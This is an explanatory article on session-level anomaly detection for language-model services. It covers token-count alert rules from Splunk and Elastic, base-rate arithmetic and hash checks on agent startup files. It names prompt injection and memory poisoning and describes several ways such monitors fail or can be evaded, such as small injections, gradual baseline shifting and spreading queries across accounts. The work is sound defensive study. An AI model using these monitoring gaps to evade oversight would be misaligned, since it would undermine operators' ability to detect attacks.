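# Session-level anomaly detection for language-model deployments: context size, first-turn structure and changes in memory

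## What a session contains and why rare attacks produce many false alarms

Session-level anomaly detection monitors the structure of whole conversations and tasks, as well as the wording of single messages, for signs of trouble in a language-model service. Companies that run chat assistants, support bots, or agents that write code or handle files usually screen messages for forbidden content, but some attacks contain little that such a screen would catch. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page, file or e-mail, and the model wrongly treats it as instructions. In memory poisoning, false or hostile text gets into the notes that a service stores and reuses in later sessions. An operator can also measure how much text the model received before the user typed anything, and check where that text came from, whether many accounts send the same template with different details,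 and whether stored notes have changed without a recorded cause.

The approach comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) quotes James P. Anderson's 1980 report, which is most often cited as the start of intrusion detection. Anderson reasoned that somebody using a stolen account makes extra use of the system, so the audit logs should show activity at odd hours and abnormal frequency of use, volumes of data and patterns of access to programs.

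### How a harness assembles one model call

A model keeps no record of the conversation from one call to the next, so other software, called the harness, has to supply everything it needs each time. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness as the execution system around a model, which determines what the model receives, which tools it may call and where state is stored. The context is all the text that goes into one call, and its length is usually given in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

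A simple harness starts the context with the operator's system instructions, followed by descriptions of the tools the model may use. It then adds startup files, which hold standing instructions such as a project's rules, and after those, recalled memory, which consists of notes from earlier sessions. The earlier turns of the current conversation follow, and the user's new message comes last. The startup context is everything already in place when the user's first message arrives.

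Take an invented session. A bookkeeper asks an agent why invoice 1182 is forty euros too high. The model outputs a request to open the invoice, the harness runs that tool and calls the model again with the result, and the model answers. The bookkeeper then writes: "Please refund the difference." That makes three calls, with these token counts:

| Part of the context | Written by | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
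|---|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | operator | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tool descriptions | operator, plug-in makers | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Startup file | bookkeeper's colleagues | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Recalled memory | harness, in earlier sessions | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Earlier turns and tool results | user, model, tools | 0 | 1,550 | 1,900 |
| Current user message | bookkeeper | 50 | 50 | 40 |
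| Total | | 5,550 | 7,100 | 7,440 |

By the third call, the bookkeeper has typed 90 of the 7,440 tokens, a little over 1%. The three calls total 20,090 tokens, but most of these are the same text sent three times, so a figure for "session size" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is the largest call or the sum of all calls.

The context loaded before the first prompt is normally much larger than the prompt itself. *Explore the context window*, a documentation page for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, shows a sample session in which 7,850 tokens are loaded before a 45-token prompt. Anthropic describes these counts as representative, so they indicate rough scale but are not measurements of real traffic.

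Real harnesses are more complicated than the invented one. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex builds its prompt. The server puts the system message, the tool definitions and the model's instructions at the front. The harness then adds a message about file and network permissions, any developer instructions, any "user instructions" (which it gathers from several sources), and a note giving the working directory and the command shell. What the user typed comes after all of these. Every message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, and both the gathered instructions and the note on the working directory have the role "user". A monitor that treats the first user-role message in a Codex log as the user's opening words will therefore be wrong every time. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) instead builds memory,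 guidance on tools and descriptions of skills into the system prompt itself. A description of what normally precedes the user's first message therefore applies to only one harness, and possibly to only one version of it.

The startup context can change even when the harness and user stay the same, because it depends on the folder where the agent starts. According to *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026), agents typically load a user's general memory files at every launch but load project-level files only when started in that project's folder. The context also changes during long sessions, when the conversation nears the model's context limit and the harness compacts it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code replaces the conversation with a structured summary, reloads most startup content, and re-reads up to five recently modified files. A log would then show the context suddenly shrinking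 and starting with new content, even without an attack.

### Four signals that single messages do not carry

Suppose somebody altered one line in the bookkeeper's stored memory overnight, replacing the supplier's bank account with a different one. The message "Please refund the difference" is still harmless by itself, so a classifier that scores each message separately correctly passes it. The evidence of the change is the difference between yesterday's memory and today's, which does not appear in any message.

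Four properties of this wider kind recur in proposals for monitoring. Size is the number of tokens in the context, at startup or in a later call, compared with what is usual for that deployment. An unusually large context can be a sign that somebody has inserted text, but a size check will also flag anyone who pastes in a long contract for a summary. First-turn structure is the kinds of text that come before the first user message, their sources and their order. To check it, an operator needs provenance, the record of where each piece came from, who wrote it and when. In the bookkeeper's session, a second block of tool descriptions from an unknown source would change this structure, but so would a newly installed plug-in.

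A template is a fixed frame of text that many prompts share, with only some slots changed. A single prompt built on a template looks like any other, so an operator has to compare sessions, often across accounts, to notice the repetition. Many honest customers also use templates. Any firm that sorts its incoming mail with a model, for example, sends the same frame all day. A memory change is unexplained if the memory differs between the end of one session and the start of the next and no logged write accounts for the difference. The altered bank account would count, even if the new line had as many tokens as the old one and left the size unchanged. But Claude Code users can edit their memory files by hand, and if nothing logs those edits, an honest correction also appears as an unexplained change.

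A session here is a group of model calls that a deployment treats as one conversation or one agent task. Session-level detection requires knowing which calls belong together, but log systems group calls differently. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations*, part of an open standard for software logs, includes a conversation identifier but requires it only "when available". The security company Elastic's published alert rules count records of single model invocations by user or by account. Without an identifier, the operator has to use accounts and timestamps to guess which calls form a session.

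### Anomalies and attacks

An anomaly is a session that differs from the baseline, which is the operator's description of normal behaviour. An attack is a session in which somebody is trying to do harm. A session can be an anomaly without being an attack. For example, if a new release of the harness adds 2,000 tokens of tool descriptions, every session that morning is an anomaly. An attack can also match the baseline if the attacker keeps to the usual size and order.

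An attacker may also manipulate the baseline. When a detector learns what is normal from past activity, an intruder can gradually train it to accept what he does. Axelsson lists this weakness in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer journal version of 2000. Such detectors may catch an attack nobody has seen before, while signature detection, which matches activity against patterns written in advance, tends to miss new attacks.

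Some writers on agents use "anomaly" more loosely, which confuses security teams who read their results. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agent systems running, defines an anomaly as any event that disrupts a task or prevents its effective completion. Most of the anomalies it lists are faults, such as invented facts, failed tool calls, instructions that drop out of a long context, and agents that stop too early or never stop. Security violations are one of the four kinds it identifies within a single agent. Operators may well want alerts about faults, but someone looking for attackers must count each of those alerts as a false alarm.

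### The arithmetic of rare attacks

How many false alarms an operator should expect follows from three numbers. Let p be the prevalence, the share of all sessions that are really malicious. Let d be the detection rate, the share of malicious sessions that the detector flags, and f the false-positive rate, the share of harmless sessions that it flags. The share of flagged sessions that are really malicious is the positive predictive value, which many papers call precision:

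precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Precision is the number of true alarms divided by the total number of alarms. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector flags 90% of malicious sessions (d = 90%) and 1% of harmless ones (f = 1%). It flags 90 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Of the 10,089 alarms, 90 are true, a precision of about 0.9%, so an analyst would on average work through more than a hundred false alarms for each attack detected.

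Even a perfect detection rate (d = 100%) would raise precision only to about 1%. Lowering the false-positive rate f helps much more. For half of the alarms to be true, f must fall to pd / (1 − p), which here is about 0.009%, or nine false alarms per 100,000 harmless sessions. That is roughly a hundredth of the detector's original false-positive rate.

Axelsson brought this argument into intrusion detection. He began with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Somebody who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. He then imagined a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate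 of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that caught 70% of intrusions would have 58% real alarms. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the staff would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones.

A detector whose alarms are half true and half false is probably not good enough. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but he interpreted studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships as showing that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time it is wrong half the time. He also compared the highest false-alarm rate he could allow with the results of the few published tests of detectors. The anomaly detectors gave false alarms at ten or more times that rate, while some signature-based ones came close to meeting it. He treated this as weak evidence, since the tests were few and he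 could not examine all of their data, and he called his own estimates of prevalence subjective.

The prevalence of malicious sessions in the example above is also an assumption, and it strongly affects precision. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue agents, reports a language-model judge that catches 95.4% of rogue runs and flags 5.6% of the others. At the benchmark's rogue rate of 8.1%, 60% of the judge's alerts are true, which *StepShield* presents as a realistic result. If only one run in 10,000 were an attack, precision would drop to 0.17%, or nearly 600 false alerts for each true one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict unethical behaviour by a model, assumes a prevalence of 8% and sets what it calls a lenient bar: at most 25% of cases missed and at least 70% precision. None of the models met it. A monitor that just met both limits could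 have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, the same miss rate and precision would require a false-positive rate of about 0.003%.

The unit that f refers to also matters. Axelsson counted false alarms per "event" of ten audit records and acknowledged that this size was a choice. In an agent deployment, the unit might be a call or a session. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 40 calls has a 33% chance of at least one flag. Errors within a session are seldom independent, so the actual chance is likely to be lower, but a rate per call still cannot be used as a rate per session.

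All of this assumes that f is known, but in practice operators estimate it from tests on collected data. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why machine-learning anomaly detection was popular in network intrusion research but rarely used in working networks. They argued that machine learning is good at recognising things similar to its training examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to recognise things unlike them. It therefore needs training data that cover everything normal, which is the closed world of the title, and ordinary network traffic varies too much for that. Errors also matter more than in product recommendation, where a poor suggestion does little harm, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and the label "unusual" doesn't explain what happened or what to do. Good public test data were also scarce. Language-model sessions seem at least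 as varied as network traffic, since harnesses, folders, plug-ins and pasted documents all change what is normal.

*(Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is garbled. It should read: "They were writing about networks, but sessions are probably at least as varied, since harnesses, folders, plug-ins and pasted documents all change what normal is.")*

A detector's precision, the share of the runs it flags that are attacks, depends heavily on which harmless runs are in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on one detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless run about 88% of the time. At a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, its precision is 7.6% when attacks make up 2% of runs and 0.4% when they make up 0.1%. The detector flags 11.8% of the benign runs but 38.7% of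 the "hard negatives", which are runs without a successful attack that are difficult to tell from one. With attacks at 2% of runs, its precision would be 11.7% if all the other runs were benign and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

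## Token-count alerts in Splunk and Elastic

Of the four signals, size is the easiest to measure, because the log entry for a model call usually includes a token count. Splunk and Elastic, which make log-search software used by security teams, both publish alert rules that rely on that count. Most of these rules are for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running Claude and other models. Splunk's *What's new* (2026) lists seven rules released on 8 July for Claude on Bedrock, including one that flags unusually large prompts.

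### Splunk's rule for large prompts

Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Unusually Large Prompts* treats an abnormally large prompt as a possible sign of prompt injection, data theft or abuse of the service. Its query works in six steps:

1. It collects the log entries for calls to Claude and reads the number of input tokens, the account and the user's name from each.
2. It drops entries without a positive token count.
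3. It computes the mean and standard deviation of the token counts over all the remaining entries.
4. It keeps the calls that exceed the mean by more than one standard deviation.
5. Of those, it keeps the calls with more than 1,000 input tokens.
6. It sorts them by size and applies a filter, empty at first, where the customer can add exceptions.

By default, the search runs every hour on the hour and covers entries from 70 to 10 minutes earlier, so the 14:00 run covers calls made between 12:50 and 13:50. The rule is off until a customer enables it. A match then creates a risk event, which adds 20 points to a running total, rather than a "finding", which would go directly to an analyst. The points are assigned to the host, even though the query also extracts the user's name. If all Bedrock logs reach Splunk through one collector, points for large prompts from many unrelated people could add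 up on the same host.

The third step causes most of the problems. The search calculates what Splunk's description calls a "statistical baseline" from only those 60 minutes, with no earlier history of normal use, so the calls being examined also determine what counts as normal. It also doesn't group the calls, so a single mean covers every user, application, account and version of Claude.

The token count also covers the whole context, so a long conversation can cross the threshold without anyone sending a large message. Splunk's list of false positives includes legitimate interactions that need large prompts, "such as complex queries or multi-turn conversations".

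### How many harmless calls exceed the threshold

Prompt lengths are skewed, with many short calls and a few very long ones, so a log-normal distribution is a better first guess than a normal one. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the lengths are normally distributed. If their standard deviation (sigma) is 1 and the median length is m, the lengths have a mean of 1.65m and a standard deviation of 2.16m. A threshold one standard deviation above the mean is then 3.81m, and about 9% of calls exceed it. If token counts were normally distributed, about 16% of calls would exceed such a threshold, whatever the mean was.

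An hour with 10,000 harmless calls would therefore produce about 900 matches if the median is above roughly 260 tokens, because the 1,000-token minimum then removes none of them. If one call in 10,000 were malicious and the rule caught every one, about one match in 900 would be a malicious call.

Mixed traffic causes a different problem. Suppose 90% of an hour's calls come from a chat application and have 500 tokens each, while 10% come from a coding agent and have 30,000 each. The mean is 3,450, the standard deviation is 8,850, and the threshold is 12,300. The rule flags every coding call, but it doesn't flag a chat call that somebody has expanded to 5,000 tokens, ten times its normal size, by inserting text.

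The threshold also changes with the share of coding calls. If they made up only 2% of the hour's calls, the threshold would be about 5,200 tokens. Once they make up half or more, it is at least 30,000 and the rule flags none of them. A 6,000-token call could therefore trigger the rule at night but not in the morning, when developers are at work and making more coding calls.

### The version with fifteen deviations

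It is not entirely clear how Splunk arrived at one standard deviation. Rulehound's *AWS Bedrock Claude Unusually Large Prompts* (2026), a catalogue entry created the day before the release, quotes a description with 15 deviations and advises users to reconcile that figure with the query. CraftedSignal's *Detecting Unusually Large Prompts to AWS Bedrock Claude Models* (2026), from the same month, gives one deviation, as does Splunk's own text, now at version 2. Splunk most likely corrected an error in the description around the time of release, but whether the query ever used 15 remains unclear.

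A threshold of 15 deviations would have a peculiar flaw. Suppose n − 1 calls have the same length and one call is longer by D tokens. The mean rises by D/n, so the long call lies D(n − 1)/n above it. The standard deviation is D/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives the long call's score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

highest possible score = (n − 1)/√n

D cancels out, and no other distribution of token counts across the calls gives a higher score. With 100 calls the maximum score is 9.9, so a million-token prompt among 99 short ones could not reach 15. A 15-deviation rule cannot fire in an hour with fewer than 227 calls.

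The table compares several thresholds. The log-normal column assumes a sigma of 1, and the last column uses the mixture of 90% chat and 10% coding calls.

| Deviations above the mean | Normal traffic flagged | Log-normal traffic flagged | Fewest calls that allow an alert | Threshold in the mixture (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 9% | 3 | 12,300 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.7% | 6 | 21,150 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 1.8% | 11 | 30,000 |
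| 15 | practically none | 0.02% | 227 | 136,200 |

A threshold as high as 15 deviations has some justification on skewed traffic, because it reduces false alarms to about two in 10,000 calls. But the chat call that is ten times too long stays below the threshold in every row, so raising the multiple reduces the number of alerts without improving detection of such calls.

### Prompt lengths in real traffic

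Several operators of model services have published data on prompt lengths, and such a rule suits these data even less well than the log-normal example. *ServeGen* (2025) found that input lengths in general-purpose production traffic fit a mixture of log-normal and Pareto distributions, the Pareto having the fatter tail. If a Pareto tail is fat enough, its theoretical variance is infinite, and the standard deviation measured in any one hour then depends mostly on the few longest calls in that hour.

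The largest public trace, described in *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026), covers 6.12 billion requests to one platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Inputs ranged from roughly 100 to 100,000 tokens, with a heavy tail. The reported totals imply averages of about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request. Over the year, inputs grew longer and outputs shorter. The platform serves a lot of role-play as well as coding, so traffic in a company's Bedrock account may be quite different.

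*State of AI* (2026) reports the same growth on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. The average length of prompt and answer together rose from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 in late 2025. The study attributes most of the growth to programming, where prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. According to Buteau's summary of the study, *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic*, coding requests routinely exceed 20,000 input tokens, so the 30,000-token coding calls in the example above are not extreme.

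### Elastic's fixed thresholds

Elastic avoids the moving mean by using fixed numbers. Elastic's *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* (2024) looks at each user's calls over the past 60 minutes and fires if three conditions hold:

- the largest prompt has more than 5,000 tokens;
- the user has made more than 10 requests;
- the average response has more than 500 tokens.

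The query then computes a risk score by multiplying the largest prompt in thousands of tokens, the number of requests, and the average response divided by 500. It keeps users who score above 10. This filter never removes anybody, because anyone who meets the three conditions scores above 55 (5 × 11 × 1). The search runs every ten minutes, so six successive runs include each call.

A comment in Elastic's early version of the rule notes that token counts depend on the model. The three thresholds stayed the same through the September 2026 update, while prompts have grown. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the average request now exceeds the 5,000-token limit, and one such request from a user is enough to meet the first condition. Even the bookkeeper's short session would meet it on the first call, which had 5,550 tokens.

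The rule therefore depends mostly on response size, which selects an odd group. Somebody who asks for a dozen long reports in an hour, with one long document attached, sets off the rule. A coding agent that reads 100,000 tokens at a time and writes short answers does not, and neither does a thief who uses a stolen account the same way. Averaging can also hide a single large extraction. One response of 4,000 tokens among 19 of 100 tokens gives an average of 295, well below the limit.

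Elastic tags the rule "Noise: Low" and lists one kind of false positive, which is authorized, monitored heavy use with a business justification. Many production applications fit this description, so the rule is probably low-noise only where few people use models heavily.

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (June 2026) flags any caller that makes 500 or more successful calls to one model within a short window. It looks for membership inference, an attack that uses many harmless-looking queries to find out whether particular data were in a model's training set. Elastic lists automated agents, chat applications, services that retrieve documents for a model, evaluation pipelines and load tests as sources of false positives, and admits that these "will exceed any fixed threshold". It adds that an attacker who works slowly or spreads the queries over several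 accounts will evade the rule, and that reliable detection needs a baseline for each caller.

### Time windows under the name of sessions

Two other Elastic rules have the phrase "over a session" in their titles, but neither query uses a session identifier. Both concern guardrails, the content filters customers can attach to models on Bedrock. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024) counts violations for each combination of user, model and account and fires at the second one, so two violations in unrelated conversations count the same as two attempts in a row. Its false positives come from user misunderstandings and overly strict policies.

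The companion rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024), looks for calls that bypass the guardrails. Its description says it finds repeated calls by the same user within one minute. The query assigns each call to a one-minute slot but ignores the slots when it counts each user's calls. It searches 60 minutes of data and fires on more than five calls, so six calls spread over an hour trigger an alert that an analyst will read as a burst within a minute. An agent can make six calls in a single ordinary task, but the only harmless cause Elastic lists is users testing new models or updated policies without guardrails.

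Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Validation Exception Errors by a Single User* groups errors by the minute and fires when there are more than three in the same minute. Because the minutes are fixed, four errors within ten seconds produce no alert if two fall in one minute and two in the next. A minute also doesn't correspond to a conversation, since one user may run three agents at once and another may leave a conversation open all afternoon.

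Elastic's *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service*, an overload rule for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, also uses one-minute windows. It lists unexpected system errors and legitimate spikes in business use as false positives.

### Slow responses as a sign of injection

Splunk has also tried to detect attacks by request duration instead of token count. Ollama is a program for running language models on one's own machines, and its server log records how long each request took. Splunk's *Ollama Suspicious Prompt Injection Jailbreak* assumes that complex, layered prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training take longer to process. The query selects requests that took more than 30 seconds, counts them in ten-minute slots for each combination of source address and server, and raises an alert if any count exceeds 170.

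The evidence on what makes requests slow does not support this idea. Nixon and colleagues found that total duration rises in proportion to output length and hardly changes with input length. Their data come from a commercial platform, and processing a long prompt may take noticeably longer on a small office machine. Even there, a harmless request for a long story would look as suspicious as an elaborate attack.

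The count of 170 makes the connection weaker still. At least 171 requests of over 30 seconds each add up to more than 5,130 seconds of waiting, so a single address would need to keep eight or nine requests open at all times. A person testing attack prompts by hand would not come close to that, but a batch job or an overloaded server easily could.

The query also rates every alert as critical. Its severity levels are medium, high and critical, but more than 50 slow requests is enough to make an alert critical, and every alert has at least 171. According to Splunk's description, the query also covers the address "/api/chat", but it never searches that address.

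Splunk marks the rule as experimental, ships it switched off, and reports that its unit and integration tests are failing. Rulehound's copy, *Ollama Suspicious Prompt Injection Jailbreak* (2025), is dated October 2025, and the rule has since reached version 4. Splunk lists complex queries that need extensive reasoning, large contexts, batch processing, and machines short of resources as sources of false positives. These are the usual reasons for a slow response, so the rule is better understood as a load monitor.

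### Better baselines and what they miss

A separate baseline for each application removes the worst error in the mixed example, because a 5,000-token chat call then stands out and a 30,000-token coding call looks ordinary. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) supports this split with a dataset of 1.48 billion requests, in which combining all the traffic hides differences between kinds of model and task. Rod Soto, who writes about these rules for Splunk, similarly warns in *Using Splunk to Monitor AWS Bedrock Claude Security* that treating service accounts like people may flood detections with noise, because the accounts run around the clock and process inputs of very different sizes.

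Splitting calls by application can be hard because a Bedrock log entry identifies the caller and the model, and several applications may share one service account. The split alone doesn't reduce the number of alerts, because a threshold of one standard deviation still flags about 9% of log-normal traffic within each application. Each application also has fewer calls, so an operator needs days or weeks of history instead of the hour used by the pooled rule. As prompts get longer, an old baseline will flag ordinary growth. A baseline that keeps updating avoids this, but a patient attacker can shift it gradually, which is the weakness Axelsson described.

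Splunk already has a rule, *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens*, that compares each caller with itself, though it measures output. It flags a caller whose largest response is more than two standard deviations above that caller's mean. Its window is also one hour, so the formula for the highest possible score applies, and a caller with five or fewer calls in that hour can never trigger it.

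Busy callers, by contrast, are likely to exceed the limit by chance. If a caller makes 100 calls and the response lengths are independent and normally distributed, there is about a 90% chance that at least one exceeds the limit. The rule depends on the longest response, which tends to be longer when there are more responses.

Splunk lists callers with little history, summaries of large documents, and automated pipelines whose output varies as sources of false positives. The rule may also miss calls whose answers are streamed piece by piece, as in Claude Code. Soto explains that Bedrock logs token counts for streamed answers in a different place than for complete ones, and the query appears to read only the counts for complete answers.

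An operator can also replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the calls from their median. One enormous call barely affects either figure, so it can't raise the threshold enough to escape detection. *Denoising Surface* (2026) reports that two public collections of chat prompts both have a median of 42 tokens, but their means are 99.8 and 207.7 because the second has a heavier tail. The drawback of this stability is that a median-based rule would flag many more of the legitimate long prompts in the second collection than a mean-based rule would.

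Suppose the chat application has a median of 500 tokens per call and a median absolute deviation of 100. Multiplying the deviation by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, so a limit five such units above the median is about 1,240 tokens. The 5,000-token call is far above that. Applying this limit to all traffic would also flag every coding call, so the median works best with separate baselines.

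Even then, detection depends on how much an application's token counts normally vary. If the coding agent has a median of 30,000 tokens and a median absolute deviation of 8,000, the same 4,500 extra tokens amount to less than half a unit. An injected instruction of 50 tokens would go undetected in either application.

The third improvement is to measure only the first call of each session, which contains the startup context plus one message. This excludes the growth of the conversation, which causes the "multi-turn" false positive on Splunk's list. The operator must know where a session begins, which none of these rules establishes. The size of a normal first call also depends on which files the harness loads, and a user who opens with a pasted contract will still set off the alert.

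A first-call check also misses everything that arrives later, including the web pages and files that tools fetch, where prompt injections often appear. To cover these, an operator could measure how much the context grows between calls. In the bookkeeper's session it grew by 1,550 tokens and then by 340. If it jumped by 20,000, the analyst would know which tool result or message to examine, though a long, legitimate invoice would cause the same jump.

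## Startup files in coding and personal agents

The token count for the first call shows how much text was loaded before the user's message arrived, but not which files it came from. In coding agents and personal assistants, much of that text comes from files on disk that people edit. An operator can check those files individually and catch a changed instruction even if the total token count stays the same.

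### What loads before the first message

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work inside a code repository and read instruction files from it. OpenClaw is a personal agent that people can use through chat apps such as Telegram and Discord. All three load instruction files, memory, skills and tool descriptions. A skill is a file of instructions for one kind of task, and the agent usually gets only the skill's name and a short description until a task requires the full file. Tool descriptions often come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

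Claude Code's main instruction file is called CLAUDE.md. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, it can exist at four levels: a company-wide file that the IT department installs, a user's personal file, a project file that the team shares, and a private file for one person's work on that project. Claude Code also looks in every folder above the one where it starts and adds any CLAUDE.md it finds there. Each file can import other files, which can import more, up to four steps deep, so one added line can bring in several documents. Anthropic notes that recent versions can load a file called AGENTS.md in place of CLAUDE.md.

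Claude Code also loads notes that the model wrote in earlier sessions. It reads an index file, MEMORY.md, up to the first 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first. More detailed notes stay on disk until the model needs them.

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes different rules for Codex. Codex reads one instruction file from the user's Codex folder, then at most one from each folder between the top of the project and the folder where it starts. If a folder has both an AGENTS.md and an AGENTS.override.md, Codex reads only the override.

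OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists eight files: AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, TOOLS.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md, HEARTBEAT.md, BOOTSTRAP.md and MEMORY.md. BOOTSTRAP.md loads only in a brand-new workspace, and MEMORY.md only if it exists. Sub-agents, which the main agent starts for part of a job, get only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md. When OpenClaw runs on top of Codex, the files reach the model differently. For example, Codex finds AGENTS.md by itself, and the model usually gets a short note about MEMORY.md instead of the file's text.

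### How much text the files and tools add

Of the 7,850 startup tokens in the sample Claude Code session, Anthropic attributes 4,200 to the product's system prompt, 1,800 to the project's CLAUDE.md, 680 to the model's notes, 450 to skill descriptions, 320 to the user's personal CLAUDE.md, 280 to details of the computer and folder, and 120 to tool names. Users can edit the CLAUDE.md files and the notes, which together make up 2,800 tokens, or 36% of the total.

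Tool descriptions can take up far more context. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* gives an example with five connected services and 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. GitHub's 35 tools account for about 26,000 tokens and Slack's 11 for about 21,000, so Slack's descriptions are on average roughly two and a half times as long as GitHub's. Anthropic has seen tool descriptions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

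Many agents no longer load every tool's full description at startup. With tool search, the agent gets a summary of the available tools and loads only the three to five it needs. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* puts the typical saving at over 85%, which would leave about 8,000 tokens in the example. Anthropic's *Tool search*, a guide for people who build their own agents, describes the feature as on by default. Switching it on can shrink the startup context by tens of thousands of tokens at once. The agent then loads full descriptions during the session, so a check that runs only at startup will miss any that have changed.

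Developers also limit how much of some files reaches the model. The table below gives the default limits, including those from OpenAI's *Agent Skills* and OpenClaw's *Configuration*.

| Agent | Text | Default limit | Beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md | none | the whole file loads |
| Claude Code | MEMORY.md | 200 lines or 25 KB | the rest stays on disk |
| Codex | all AGENTS.md files together | 32 KiB | Codex stops adding files |
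| Codex | list of skills | about 2% of the context window | Codex shortens the descriptions |
| OpenClaw | each startup file | 20,000 characters | OpenClaw truncates the file |
| OpenClaw | all startup files together | 60,000 characters | OpenClaw truncates files |

OpenClaw has changed its total limit on startup files at least twice. The developer gumadeiras raised it from 24,000 to 150,000 characters in the code change *Agents*, and an older copy of OpenClaw's documentation, *System Prompt* (2026), dates this to 16 February 2026. OpenClaw has since lowered the limit to 60,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, the three limits are about 6,000, 37,500 and 15,000 tokens.

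Suppose an OpenClaw user has six startup files of 16,000 characters each, or 96,000 in total. The model would receive at most 24,000 characters under the first limit, all 96,000 under the second and at most 60,000 under the third. An alert on total size would probably fire at both software updates, even if nobody had edited a file.

The token totals in two agents' accounts of their own startup contexts vary widely. Each account covers a single deployment, and no outsider has checked either one. The first agent, autogent, runs on GitHub's Copilot. Its post *The Hidden Cost of Instructions* reports 12,956 tokens, of which 12,455 are instructions and 501 are descriptions of 11 tools. autogent estimated these counts by dividing the number of characters by four. The post presents the total as the startup context of every session in Copilot's command-line tool, but most of the text probably came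 from autogent's own instruction files.

The second account, *How I Shrunk My Own Context From the Inside* (Bob, 2026), is a post that an autonomous agent wrote about itself. It reports a median startup prompt of 196,000 tokens, which is 98% of a 200,000-token window. The post describes this as about 94%, but its own table shows only 2% of the window left. A collection of 162 stored "lessons" contributed about 89,000 tokens.

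The 196,000-token figure is for a harness called gptme. The same agent had a median of 35,000 tokens under Claude Code and 18,000 under Codex, so a size baseline also applies to only one harness.

### Checking each file against a record

A better monitor also records each file's hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the contents. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so a comparison reveals edits that leave the size unchanged. The monitor works in four steps:

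1. List the files that should load for this harness, version and folder, and note which possible files should be absent.
2. Record the size, hash and source of each file, both on disk and as the model receives it.
3. Compare these records with what actually loads, at every start and whenever a file loads later.
4. Match each difference to an approved change, such as a reviewed edit or a software release, and raise an alert if there is none.

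The monitor's list of startup files needs to include files that don't exist yet, because a new file can override an old one. If somebody adds an AGENTS.override.md to a folder, Codex stops reading the AGENTS.md beside it. The old file keeps its size and hash, so a monitor that checks only known files will find no change even though the agent now has different instructions.

The second step covers both the stored file and the text the model receives, because the harness may change the text before passing it on. Claude Code removes most HTML comments, which maintainers use for notes to each other, and adds the text of imported files. OpenClaw lets other code on the system replace a startup file's contents as the file loads, for example to give the agent a different personality.

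The agents' own logs can supply much of this information. Claude Code can run a script that records which instruction files load, when and why. Codex can log the files it loads if the user turns this on. OpenClaw has a command that shows the size of each file on disk next to the size of the text the model receives.

The comparison can miss instruction files if it runs at the wrong time. The personal blog post *Intercepting Prompt Injection at the Syscall Level* (jedi.be) points out that Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md before the agent uses any tools, so a security check that waits for tool use misses the initial load. A check that runs only at startup misses instruction files in subfolders, which Claude Code loads when the model first reads something there. Claude Code also rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md after compacting a long conversation, so an edit made during a session can take effect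 in that same session.

OpenClaw's developers apply the fourth step to their own prompts. They keep approved copies of the prompts that OpenClaw builds for a Telegram chat, a Discord group and a heartbeat (a turn that runs without a user message). Automated tests compare new prompts with these copies, so a developer who changes a prompt also has to update the copy, and reviewers see both edits together. The tests don't cover the files in each user's workspace, and Codex may add more text after OpenClaw passes on its part of the prompt.

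OpenClaw's prompt also includes a hash for each skill, with an instruction to reread the skill if its hash changes. This keeps the model up to date, but it doesn't check whether anyone approved the new version.

To see how the steps work together, suppose the bookkeeper's agent gets a new plug-in overnight and somebody also edits its startup file without approval:

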